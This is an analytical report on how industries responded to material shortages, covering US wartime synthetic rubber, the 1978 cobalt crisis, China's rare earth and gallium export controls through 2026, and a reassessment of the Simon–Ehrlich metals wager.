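Butadiene caused most of the delay. Chemical companies already sold styrene, and polymerisation gave little trouble, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so Americans had hardly any experience making it in bulk.

Manufacturers could make synthetic rubber from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil's plan used only petroleum, which suited the company because it wanted new markets for its refinery by-products. Jones later told the rubber survey committee he had thought that "all you could do with alcohol was to drink it". A Senate committee argued for alcohol, which distillers could make from surplus grain, and officials added it to the programme in 1942.

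The alcohol plants were simpler to build than the petroleum plants and started sooner. They supplied 82 percent of butadiene in 1943 and 65 percent in 1944, and at their peak ran at about twice their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944. They needed the same refinery gases, equipment and skilled workers as the producers of aviation fuel, which often had priority.

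Solo concludes that almost all the resources spent on petroleum-based butadiene were wasted as far as the war effort was concerned. Field agrees that alcohol would have been faster and cheaper in wartime. Officials had some excuse for favouring petroleum, because advisers had told them early in 1942 that explosives makers and other users needed all the alcohol. Petroleum was also the cheaper raw material in the long run, and the industry relied on it after the war. But the emergency programme needed butadiene in 1943, and the simpler alcohol process was the better way to get it.

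### How the country got through 1942 and 1943

The United States had a stockpile of 634,152 long tons of natural rubber in April 1942, enough for less than ten months at the 1941 rate of use. It made the stockpile last mainly by cutting total consumption, which fell by half in 1942.

Civilian drivers bore much of the cut. Conant and colleagues found that tyres on private cars were wearing out eight times as fast as owners were replacing them. They recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which they expected to make tyres last nearly 40 percent longer. They also proposed rationing petrol to reduce average driving from 6,700 miles a year to 5,000. The country had plenty of petrol, but rationing it was the surest way to save tyres. The government adopted both measures.

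Reclaimed rubber also helped. A public collection in the summer of 1942 brought in about 400,000 tons of scrap, which could yield 300,000 tons of usable material. But reclaiming plants were already busy and would have needed about a year to expand significantly. Tyres containing reclaimed rubber lasted less than half as long as tyres made from new natural rubber.

New sources of natural rubber were disappointing. Latin America provided only 26,200 tons in 1943. Congress funded guayule cultivation in March 1942, but the shrub takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much rubber.

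Field argues that a larger stockpile would have been better than the synthetic programme. He estimates that buying and storing as much natural rubber as the programme produced during the war would have cost $780 million, compared with about $2.2 billion to build and run the plants. This assumes that the government could have bought another 1.34 million tons at 20 cents a pound. Jones maintained that aggressive buying would have led growers to hold back rubber in the hope of higher prices. Field replies that growers had a lot of spare capacity and Jones could have threatened them with synthetic competition. The exact saving is doubtful, but even a smaller extra stockpile would have made the delays of 1943 less dangerous.

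### Why natural rubber survived

Natural rubber was still scarce in the first half of 1944, but stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled, from 43,806 tons to 104,495. Factories could not use all the synthetic rubber because most products needed some natural rubber in the mix and the blends took longer to process.

Large truck and aircraft tyres were the hardest to make from GR-S. A tyre flexes as it turns, and GR-S gives off more heat than natural rubber when it flexes. A car tyre is thin enough to shed the heat, but a thick tyre under a heavy load can get hot enough to fail. Unvulcanised GR-S is also less sticky, so the layers of a tyre hold together less well during assembly. Natural rubber also resists tearing better, partly because its regular chains line up and form crystals when stretched.

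The government therefore reserved natural rubber for the products that most needed it. Tyres took about 90 percent of the permitted amount during the war, compared with 70 to 72 percent before it, according to the *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs* (Wilson, 1945).

After the war, natural rubber regained its lead over synthetic worldwide. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported in 1943 that GR-S sold for 36 cents a pound, while most plantations could make money at 8 or 9 cents. Once Southeast Asian rubber returned, some American synthetic plants closed. Natural rubber supplied roughly three-quarters of world use in about 1950, and synthetic did not overtake it again until the early 1960s, more than fifty years after Hofmann's patent.

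Natural rubber has since recovered some of its share. In 1995 the world produced about 9.1 million tons of synthetic rubber, according to the US International Trade Commission, and roughly 6 million tons of natural rubber, which made up 40 percent of the total. By the early 2020s natural rubber's share was a little under half. Radial tyres, which became standard in the late twentieth century, need more natural rubber than older designs.

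Heavy tyres provide a second measure of how long invention takes. The government spent $40.9 million on synthetic rubber research up to 1952, partly to find a rubber that stayed cool enough for them. Solo blames the slow progress on the terms of the programme, because companies had to share their results and earned the same fee whether or not they improved anything. Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, also judges the research a failure and concludes that competition would have produced more innovation. Private companies used new catalysts to make a close copy of natural rubber in the mid-1950s, about twelve years after the wartime shortage had made the need obvious. By comparison, the country had built an entire industry around GR-S in two years.

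### Which lag should a forecaster use?

Germany began using more synthetic rubber than natural in 1940, when it used 40,500 tons of synthetic and 27,000 tons of natural, according to Solo's figures. The table uses Buna S as the laboratory proof for both countries because methyl rubber and its predecessors were not good enough for tyres.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1914 (blockade) | 1930 (Eisenhower's report) |
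| Start of serious research | 1906 | 1906, in Germany |
| Laboratory proof | 1929 | 1929, in Germany |
| First commercial plant | 1937 | 1942 |
| Wartime crossover | 1940 | 1944 |
| *Lag, first patent (1909) to crossover* | 31 years | 35 years |
| *Lag, laboratory proof to crossover* | 11 years | 15 years |
| *Lag, loss of supply to crossover* | about 1 year, from 1939 | about 2 years, from 1942 |

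Eisenhower's warning was not public, so the American date is generous. Germany's shortest lag also understates how long the change took, because Germany had been building plants for several years before the British blockade resumed in 1939.

The two-year lag applies when a substitute is already made in a factory somewhere, its raw materials are available and a buyer will pay almost any price. It is the time needed to build plants, as in BASF's wartime expansion of ammonia production. Even then, a forecaster should add time for any step that nobody has done on a large scale, as making butadiene from petroleum showed.

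When no adequate substitute exists, the 35-year lag is closer to what happened, but it includes long periods when cheap natural rubber removed the reason to continue research. That figure suits a material whose price rises and falls, so that research funding comes and goes. If the shortage is likely to last and someone will pay for research throughout, the 14 years of active work that led to Buna S and the 12 years it took to copy natural rubber are better guides. Neither of these includes the time needed to build factories.

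## How have manufacturers coped with metal shortages since 1978?

During the Second World War, the American government paid almost any price for synthetic rubber. In peacetime, manufacturers who run short of a metal usually have to pay for their own solutions, which can become worthless if the metal's price falls. Cobalt became scarce in 1978 and rare earths in 2010, and since 2023 China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and several rare earths.

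Companies generally responded first by using up stocks, saving material and switching to products that already existed. After the first two shortages, new designs took five or six years to appear, and much of the research faded once prices fell.

### Cobalt after the rebellion in Zaire

Manufacturers use cobalt in jet engines, magnets, cutting tools, paints and ceramics. In the early 1970s Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and neighbouring Zambia controlled about two-thirds of world production. The United States used more cobalt than any other country but mined none. *Material Availability and the Supply Chain* (Alonso, Field and colleagues, 2007) describes what happened when rebels invaded Zaire's mining province.

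In May 1978 about 5,000 rebels cut the main power line to the mines around Kolwezi, Zaire. The mines lost power for five days. One flooded and took two months to return to full capacity. About 200 Europeans died and the rest left, including most of the expert contractors. Even so, Zaire produced more cobalt in 1978 than in an average year from 1975 to 1977.

The price of cobalt rose anyway, from $5.20 a pound in 1977 to $25 in February 1979, nine months after the invasion. Some dealers charged $45. Demand was already growing, and worried buyers hoarded cobalt. The US government had also tightened the market in 1976, when it stopped selling cobalt from its defence stockpile and set a target that would have required it to buy about 44 million pounds, or two and a half years of American use.

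The shortage was therefore largely a panic, but manufacturers still had to pay the price. Alonso and colleagues list how much cobalt each American industry used, in millions of pounds a year:

| Use | 1975–77 average | 1978 | 1979–81 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, including jet engines | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Electrical, including magnets | 4.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Machinery | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
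| Paints | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Chemicals | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Ceramics | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Total, including other uses | 17.4 | 20.4 | 16.1 |

When cobalt became scarce, magnet makers quickly switched from their usual alloy, alnico, which is made of aluminium, nickel and cobalt. Companies were already developing magnets from cobalt and a rare earth, which were stronger, so each product needed a smaller magnet. Electrical use of cobalt averaged 39 percent less in 1979–81 than in 1978. Makers of paints and ceramics also cut their cobalt use sharply, probably because they had easy alternatives.

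Jet-engine makers had few alternatives to cobalt, and their orders were growing. Some switched to nickel-based alloys, and the industry developed a way to recycle its scrap, but transport's use of cobalt still rose by a quarter. Across all industries, the amount of cobalt recovered from scrap doubled after 1978.

New supply took longer to develop. Zambia opened a refinery in December 1979, nineteen months after the invasion. American companies considered reopening a mine in Idaho and collecting metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor, but lost interest when the price fell in the 1980s.

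The last and most important invention was a magnet made of neodymium, iron and boron, which General Motors and Sumitomo Special Metals, a Japanese company, announced separately in 1983. It contained no cobalt and was stronger than rare-earth-cobalt magnets. The high price of cobalt had encouraged this research, but a stronger magnet made mostly of iron would probably have been profitable even if cobalt had been cheap. The new magnet also made its users dependent on rare earths.

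### Batteries without cobalt

Batteries later became the largest use of cobalt. Many early electric cars used lithium-ion cells in which one electrode contained equal parts nickel, manganese and cobalt. Manufacturers gradually shifted to eight parts nickel, one part manganese and one part cobalt, which cut cobalt's share of the three metals from a third to a tenth.

Lithium iron phosphate cells contain no cobalt. A group led by John Goodenough at the University of Texas published the chemistry in 1997, about twenty years before the cobalt price became a problem for carmakers. The cells were therefore a known substitute, although they stored less energy per kilogram. Chinese manufacturers partly made up for this by packing the cells more tightly.

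The price of cobalt roughly quadrupled between early 2016 and the spring of 2018, then lost most of that gain by mid-2019. Lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain no cobalt, rose from less than a fifth of the world's electric-car battery capacity in 2020 to almost half in 2024. Most of the switch came after cobalt had become cheap again. Fear of another price rise may have contributed, but these cells also contain no nickel and last longer, so cobalt was only one reason to choose them.

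Congo has since limited its cobalt exports, and the metal's price rose by about 130 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. By then, roughly half of the electric-car battery market no longer needed cobalt. American factories built for other battery chemistries have also begun switching. Leggett (2026), in *Ultium Cells launches production of LFP batteries for Energy Storage Systems*, reports that a joint venture of General Motors and the Korean company LG has begun making lithium iron phosphate cells in Tennessee for energy storage systems rather than cars.

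### China's rare earth limits of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals with such similar chemistry that separating them is slow and expensive. China mined 98 percent of the world's supply in 2009, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. In July 2010 China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. On September 7 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats in disputed waters, and reports soon followed that China had stopped all rare earth shipments to Japan.

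Prices peaked in mid-to-late 2011, a year or more after the quota cut. Terbium and europium, already expensive, rose about tenfold, while cheap cerium rose about 45-fold. A quota on weight would explain this pattern. An exporter limited to a certain tonnage would choose terbium over cerium unless cerium's price rose by a similar number of dollars, which was a far larger percentage of its original price.

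One of the first responses to China's restrictions on rare earth exports was to evade them. According to Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, the Chinese government could not police thousands of small miners, and some of their output left through neighbouring countries. Oil refineries temporarily changed their catalysts, magnet makers adjusted their alloys to use less of the scarce metals, and some customers switched to other technologies. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, argue that adjustments like these kept the embargo's cost to Japan low. They studied the embargo because it looked like an ideal case for effective sanctions.

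Stockpiles helped less than they might have. Alfaro and colleagues note that some companies would not sell their rare earths because they feared running out.

New mines and refineries were slow to open. The Australian company Lynas began producing rare earths at a Malaysian plant in 2013, nearly three years after the quota cut, although Malaysia had approved the plant in 2007. In California, Molycorp worked to reopen the Mountain Pass mine, once the world's main source of rare earths, but went bankrupt in 2015. The mine restarted under new owners in 2018.

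Prices began to fall before the Malaysian plant opened, probably because of smuggling, more sparing use, substitution and the end of panic buying. Human Progress says prices quickly returned to their old level, while Alfaro and colleagues say they stayed high for about five years. Both are partly right, because prices dropped far below their peaks within two years but stayed above 2009 levels for longer. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

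### How magnet makers saved dysprosium

Dysprosium keeps neodymium magnets working in hot motors, and it is among the hardest rare earths to replace. Magnet makers learned to use much less of it by putting it only where it helps most.

A neodymium magnet consists of crystal grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across. In a hot motor, a grain's magnetism can flip, so that it no longer adds to the magnet's pull. The flip usually starts at defects on the grain's surface and spreads inwards. Replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium makes flipping harder but also weakens the magnet, because dysprosium's magnetism opposes that of the iron.

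In the older method, manufacturers melted dysprosium together with the other metals, which spread it through every grain. In the newer method, grain boundary diffusion, they make a magnet with little or no dysprosium, coat it with a dysprosium compound and heat it to about 900°C. The thin, neodymium-rich layer between the grains melts, and dysprosium travels along it and enters only the outer skin of each grain. This makes the skin's magnetization harder to reverse, while the core keeps its full magnetic strength.

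If the grains are spheres five micrometres across and dysprosium enters only the outermost quarter of a micrometre, that layer makes up 27 percent of each grain's volume. The manufacturer therefore needs about a quarter as much dysprosium for the same concentration at the surface. The method works best on thin magnets because dysprosium penetrates only a few millimetres, which is one reason actual savings vary.

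Shin-Etsu, a Japanese chemical company, published the method in the mid-2000s, so it was available when prices jumped, but factories needed new equipment to use it. Equipment is still an obstacle in 2026. The International Energy Agency reports that patents cover much of the technology, and that the only equipment supplier outside China reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers.

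Carmakers also tried to avoid the magnets altogether. By January 2012, eighteen months after the quota cut, Toyota was in the advanced stages of developing an induction motor for its hybrids (Wilson, 2026, *Toyota hybrid motors avoid rare earth metals*). Induction motors, which engineers have built since the nineteenth century, use current in the rotor instead of magnets. But they are less efficient than magnet motors, and carmakers now use them mostly as secondary motors.

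Magnets without dysprosium were more successful. In 2016 Honda and the Japanese steelmaker Daido announced a neodymium magnet without dysprosium or terbium for a hybrid car. Its grains were much finer than usual, which, like adding dysprosium, makes the magnetism harder to flip. It reached the market about six years after the quota cut, by which time rare earths were cheap again.

### What the patents show

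Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the 2010 shortage led to more invention across manufacturing. They estimated how much of five rare earths each industry uses, directly and through its suppliers, and gave more weight to elements that are hard to replace. Makers of storage batteries used the most. They collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used the language model GPT-4 to assign each one to an industry and identify those that describe ways to use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them.

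Outside China, patents grew faster after 2010 in the exposed industries than in others, as expected if the shortage prompted these inventions. An industry whose exposure was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical gap between industries) above average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after the shock. The increase in China, where rare earths were still plentiful, was too small to distinguish from chance. The theory of directed technical change predicts this pattern for an input that is hard to replace.

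Exports and productivity also grew faster in the more exposed industries. Export growth was 0.35 percentage points a year higher for each standard deviation of exposure. Alfaro and colleagues conclude that China's policy may have helped the foreign industries it was meant to hurt. In their economic model, new technology offsets almost all of the damage to other countries.

The patent result is plausible, although GPT-4 classified patents loosely. One patent it counted as an improvement in rare earth use was for golf balls containing rubber made with a neodymium catalyst. The export result is harder to accept as an effect of saving rare earths. The International Energy Agency calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, so using less of them would hardly make cars cheaper to export. The battery and electrical control industries may have been growing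 for other reasons. Alfaro and colleagues adjust for demand and subsidies and find no similar growth in the same industries in China, which makes a worldwide boom a less likely explanation, but local causes remain possible.

Companies started working to reduce their use of rare earths almost at once. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and others announced plans to do so in 2010. About a year after prices peaked, the Korean company Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor without magnets and cited the recent rise in rare earth prices as a reason. The surge in patents ended after 2015, when China lifted its quotas.

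### The controls of 2023 to 2026

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. Gallium goes into fast chips and radar, and germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre. In December 2024 China banned sales of both to the United States, then suspended the ban in November 2025 after trade talks. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until January 27, 2027, but a separate ban on sales to American military users remains.

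The rare earth controls did more visible damage. In April 2025 China introduced licences for seven elements, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift hatchback on May 26, seven weeks after the controls began. Other carmakers also cut production.

These stoppages happened because carmakers' suppliers could not get export licences, not because prices were high. Rare earths are such a small part of the cost of a car that carmakers could have paid several times the usual price. The small cost also meant they had little to gain from using less, so few had prepared.

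In October 2025 China announced much broader rare earth controls, then suspended them the following month. It has now extended that suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements for seven elements are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

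Prices outside China have continued to climb. The table compares them with prices inside China. The spring figures are the International Energy Agency's for Europe, and the November figures come from Wang (2026), *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha.

| Material | Price outside China, spring 2026 | Price outside China, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | about 5 times the Chinese price | 12 times |
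| Germanium | almost 3 times | not listed |
| Dysprosium | about 5 times | about 20 times |
| Terbium | about 5 times | about 8 times |
| Yttrium oxide | not listed | about 125 times |

Yttrium is the most extreme case. Manufacturers use it in coatings that protect turbine blades from heat and the inside of chipmaking machines from corrosive gas. By September 2026 its price in Europe was 174 times its price at the end of 2024, according to *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (Wu, 2026). China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. Japan imported some from other countries, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent.

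Two North American coating companies reported in February 2026, ten months after the controls began, that they had paused some production. One reserved its remaining yttrium for engine makers and other large customers, and the other ran out and stopped selling some products. As of November, two companies further along the supply chain, the Japanese chipmaker Kioxia and the aircraft engine parts maker IHI, said their production was unaffected. Wang suggests that large customers' stocks may be protecting them for now.

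The yttrium market is normally tiny, so few companies outside China had reason to build a yttrium refinery. Ore mined worldwide in 2025 contained the equivalent of 10,000 to 15,000 tons of yttrium oxide, worth only about $90 million to $140 million at Chinese prices. The oxide now sells for about $1,650 a kilogram in North America, compared with $9 in China, but a refinery takes years to build and the price gap could close before it opens, as investors saw at Mountain Pass.

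One answer is a guaranteed minimum price. ChinaTechNews.com's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) describes a ten-year agreement in which the US Department of Defense guarantees the mine's current owner, MP Materials, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. The company recorded $8.1 million in income from this guarantee in the third quarter of 2026.

New supplies of yttrium are starting to arrive in small amounts. On November 9, 2026, nineteen months after the controls began, USA Rare Earth announced that its demonstration plant in Colorado had delivered its first yttrium oxide to a customer. Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and a Brazilian mine is expected to start supplying ore to a French refinery that year. Shin-Etsu plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a Japanese refinery that could process yttrium and 15 other rare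 earths.

Carmakers had more alternatives. Renault already sold cars with wire coils instead of magnets in their rotors, although magnet motors still powered 90 percent of electric cars in late 2025 (Chevillot 2025, *All about electric motors with no rare earths*). Tesla's Cybercab now runs on a motor without rare earths (Dow 2026, *Tesla's new rare-earth-free EV motor is a big deal*). The motor is smaller and lighter than those in the Model 3 and Model Y, but Tesla uses it in only one model so far (Dexter 2026, *Tesla создала электромотор без редкоземельных металлов*). Tesla announced plans for such a motor in March 2023, so the 2025 controls cannot have prompted the work. Honda has invested in Niron, an American company that makes magnets without rare earths (Leggett 2026, *Honda invests in US-based rare-earth-free magnet company*).

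### Did thrift come first and invention last?

The table gives the time from each shock to some of the best-documented responses. The shocks are the invasion of May 1978, the quota cut of July 2010 and the licences of April 2025.

| Response | Cobalt, 1978 | Rare earths, 2010 | Rare earths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | More recycling: from about 1979 | Leaner magnet alloys: under 3 years | Rationing of yttrium: 10 months or less |
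| Known substitute | Rare-earth-cobalt magnets: 1 to 3 years | Other refinery catalysts: under 3 years | Magnet-free motors: already on sale |
| New supply | Zambian refinery: 19 months | Malaysian refinery: about 3 years | Colorado yttrium: 19 months |
| New design | Magnet without cobalt: 5 years | Magnet without dysprosium: 6 years | None yet that began after the controls |

New designs came last, but it isn't clear that manufacturers found ways to save metal before they switched to known substitutes. A refinery could change its catalyst about as easily as a magnet maker could adjust an alloy. Some ways of saving metal were slow, because grain boundary diffusion needed special equipment and jet-engine makers had to develop a way to recycle their scrap. Research on new designs also began early, but the work took years.

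Once prices fell, companies tended to finish projects that were nearly ready but start fewer new ones. Honda introduced its magnet in 2016, but patenting across the field declined and Molycorp went bankrupt. Some Japanese buyers were more patient. The trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011 and received its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia fourteen years later, in October 2025.

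Other countries reduced China's share of rare earth mining from 98 percent in 2009 to about 60 percent, but magnet making became more concentrated in China over the same period. China now makes almost 95 percent of the world's permanent magnets, up from about half two decades ago, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. The shortage of 2010 led to useful ways to use less dysprosium, but most carmakers went back to buying Chinese magnets when they became cheap.

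## What did the Simon–Ehrlich wager show?

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not become more expensive over the next ten years. Simon won, and all five became cheaper after inflation. Prices fell mainly because they had started high, demand was weak, and new supply became available, although people still cite the result as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity. The substitutes that reduced demand for these metals in the 1980s had mostly been invented before the bet began.

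### The terms and the cheque

Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned that a growing population would outrun the world's resources. Simon thought more people would mean more ideas. He offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run, and let his opponent choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich, John Harte and John Holdren accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* reports that Simon then reduced the stake to $1,000.

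Ehrlich's group bought, on paper, $200 worth of each metal at the prices of September 29, 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would reprice the same quantities and adjust for inflation. If the metals had gained real value, Simon would pay Ehrlich's group the difference, and if they had lost value, the group would pay Simon. Ehrlich's group could lose at most the initial value of the metals, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

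In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. American consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent since 1980, so the basket, which began at $1,000, would have had to be worth about $1,580 to keep up. It was worth about $1,004. The shortfall of $576 was in 1990 dollars, equal to about $365 in 1980 dollars, so the basket had lost about 36 percent of its real value rather than more than half.

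| Metal | Change in real price, 1980 to 1990 |
|---|---|
| Tin | down 72% |
| Tungsten | down more than 60% |
| Chromium | down 40% |
| Copper | down about 20% |
| Nickel | slightly down |

The figures for tin and chromium come from September prices, which fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound for tin and from $3.90 to $3.70 for chromium. The other three use annual averages from Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), so the five do not average exactly 36 percent. Our World in Data found only a slight fall for chromium, perhaps because it followed the price of a different form of the metal. By its figures, chromium and nickel would have been above their 1980 prices if the bet had ended in 1989.

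Tin accounts for about $144 of the $365. If its real price had not changed, Simon would still have won, but by much less.

### Why the prices fell

Ehrlich's group bought at a bad time, after the real price of their metals had risen by more than half since the mid-1950s. The same quantities would have cost roughly $640 then, in 1980 dollars. In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his history of the wager, Sabin (2013) writes that Simon might not have won if the bet had started in a different year.

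Demand for metals was weak even before the recession of the early 1980s. Hans Landsberg's *The Global Slump in Metals*, published in the mid-1980s by the research institute Resources for the Future, reported that Western countries' use of the major metals had stopped growing in about 1972–74, after more than two decades of steady increase. Economies were growing more slowly, and high interest rates discouraged companies from building factories and buying machinery, which contain a lot of metal.

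Landsberg also reported Tilton's estimate that nearly half of the slowdown for nickel came from using less metal per dollar of output. That half includes thrift and substitution, but also the shift from goods to services, which had nothing to do with scarce metal. For copper, use per dollar of output had fallen faster before 1974 than afterwards, so the slowdown must have come from weaker economic growth.

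Aluminium, which was not in the bet, went through the same slump. USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013) describes oversupply, weak demand and tumbling prices in the early 1980s. The price rose dramatically in 1987 and 1988, after producers had closed excess capacity and demand for cans and car parts had grown. Either side could have won a bet on aluminium, depending on the year it ended.

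**Tin.** High prices in the late 1970s led packaging companies to switch to aluminium and plastic, and miners to open rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon. Under the International Tin Agreement, a council of governments tried to support the price by keeping about a quarter of the world's annual production off the market, but the price had fallen to $5.50 a pound by October 1985, when the council ran out of money. Five months later tin cost $2.50. Thousands of miners lost their jobs. By 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*, around 40 percent of the world's tin came from Brazil and China, which did not belong to the cartel that producers had formed to restore the price.

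Aluminium and plastic were known substitutes, and most of the savings in tinplate cans that Tilton measured came before 1978. The technology helped reduce demand for tin during the bet, but tin's price in 1980 did not lead to its invention.

**Copper.** The price jumped in the winter of 1979–80, shortly before the bet, and was back near 60 cents a pound by the middle of the decade. American producers survived by cutting costs, which later let them sell at lower prices. Shipments of copper telecommunications cable also fell sharply between 1980 and 1985, after peaking in 1979. Popular accounts credit glass fibre with replacing this cable, but an expert quoted by the scrap-recycling trade association ISRI (1996) attributed much of the fall to other technical changes. The first glass fibre clear enough for telephone lines was made in 1970, when copper was not especially scarce, by developers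 who wanted to carry more calls.

**Chromium and nickel.** Both metals go mainly into stainless steel, so the lack of investment hurt both. American officials had worried that unfriendly governments would cut off chromium supplies, but Landsberg wrote that by the mid-1980s the exporters were more worried about keeping their customers. New nickel mines had ended the dominance of one Canadian company.

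Manufacturers needed fewer tungsten cutting tools and drills in the recession. China, the largest tungsten producer, was also exporting more. Ceramic tools replaced some tungsten ones, but toolmakers had sold ceramic tools since the 1950s.

It is hard to find a substitute for any of the five metals whose development began after September 1980 and which lowered the metal's price by 1990. Older inventions clearly mattered, especially for tin. The available figures do not allow an exact division of the $576.07 among its causes, but new supply and weak demand probably explain more of it than technology does, and technology prompted by scarcity explains very little.

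### Would Simon have won in other decades?

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for every possible starting year from 1900, using prices up to 2008. For each starting year, they tracked the real value of a basket that began with equal dollar amounts of the five metals, over both ten and 25 years.

Other analyses changed the method. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treated the wager as a financial investment and simulated many repeats of it. Our World in Data evaluated a separate bet on each metal in each calendar decade. Human Progress, which shares Simon's outlook, divided metal prices by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers instead of adjusting for inflation.

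| Version of the bet | Share won by Ehrlich |
|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten years | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 59.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulated | 63% |
| Our World in Data, one metal at a time | about half |
| Human Progress, relative to wages | 45.8% |
| Human Progress, relative to wages, without war years | 30.1% |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and the decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich out of 99. The choice of metals mattered less. A review of the 2022 paper, *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet*, reports that Ehrlich would also have lost with a wider selection of commodities, though he might have lost a few hundred dollars less.

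Simon had said that he was more likely to win than lose over any ten years, and that his chances improved with time, according to The Skeptical Liberal's *The Simon-Ehrlich Wager* (2005). In the figures of Kiel and colleagues, his chances rose only from 38.4 to 40.5 percent when the bet lasted 25 years. However, the 84 intervals of 25 years overlap heavily, and the data contain only four separate ones, too few to tell whether his chances improved with time.

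The rules of the bet favour Ehrlich, because a price can rise by any amount but can't fall by more than 100 percent. Winning most such bets therefore wouldn't show that metals usually become scarcer. Suppose he starts with $200, split equally between two metals, and each is independently as likely to double in price over ten years as to halve. He ends with $400 if both double, $250 if one doubles and the other halves, and $100 if both halve. He wins three times out of four, even though a price that doubles in one decade and halves in the next ends up where it started.

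The prices of real metals tend to rise and fall together, which makes this advantage smaller. The advantage may still explain why Ehrlich wins about 60 percent of bets on a basket but only about half of bets on single metals.

Large price rises also distort the average result. Kiel and colleagues found an average real gain for Ehrlich of 12.8 percent over ten years. An earlier version, *Luck or Skill?* (2009), stopped at 2007 and gave an average of 10.5 percent. Adding one more interval, 1998 to 2008, could raise the average that much only if the basket more than tripled in real value in that decade.

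The wage-based versions measure how much metal an hour's wages can buy, rather than the metal's real price. If the real price of copper stays the same for a century while real hourly pay rises eightfold, an hour's wages buy eight times as much copper. The worker is better off, but the gain may have come entirely from better farms and factories. Leaving out the years when the United States was at war is easier to justify, since the original contract would have lapsed if the country had been at war on the settlement date. But it also removes some of the periods when metal was scarcest.

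### Metal prices since 1900

The price of the five-metal basket rose about thirtyfold between 1900 and 2019, according to Human Progress. American consumer prices rose by about the same amount, so the real price ended close to where it started. Our World in Data also finds large swings but little overall change in the prices of most of the metals, even though the world now mines about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900.

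This record is the best evidence for Simon's side, and it is much stronger than the wager. It is less informative about very fast growth. Copper output has grown fortyfold since 1900, doubling about every 23 years, and nickel output has grown 250-fold, doubling about every 16. Steady prices at those rates do not show that miners could keep prices steady if output had to double every year.

The price trend may have turned slightly upwards. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) uses price series compiled by the economist David Jacks, which show a modest rise since 1950 across 42 commodities. China's industrialisation pushed up metal prices in the 2000s, and in 2010 chromium, copper and nickel were all above their 1980 levels in real terms. By 2024 only copper and chromium still were. Kirchner calculates that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet that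 began in 1900, but the boom of the 2000s and the war in Ukraine made the result less clear.

Since then tungsten has become much more expensive outside China, which began requiring export licences for it in February 2025. In Rotterdam, the price of ammonium paratungstate, a refined form, rose from about $300 per metric ton unit (10 kilograms of tungsten oxide) in mid-2024 to about $3,000 in May 2026, according to 金融界's *APT国际价格两年涨约9倍，多国调整钨政策，全球钨资源争夺升温* (2026). If somebody had repeated the bet in mid-2024 and settled it two years later at Rotterdam prices, Ehrlich's side would have won even if the other four metals had become worthless.

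Ehrlich would probably also have won the original bet if it had run until now. In 1980 a metric ton unit of tungsten in ore cost about $143, or roughly $560 in 2025 dollars. The comparison is rough because ore is cheaper than the refined product, but $200 of tungsten bought in 1980 would now be worth nearly as much as the whole original basket. Copper and chromium prices already favored Ehrlich in 2024.

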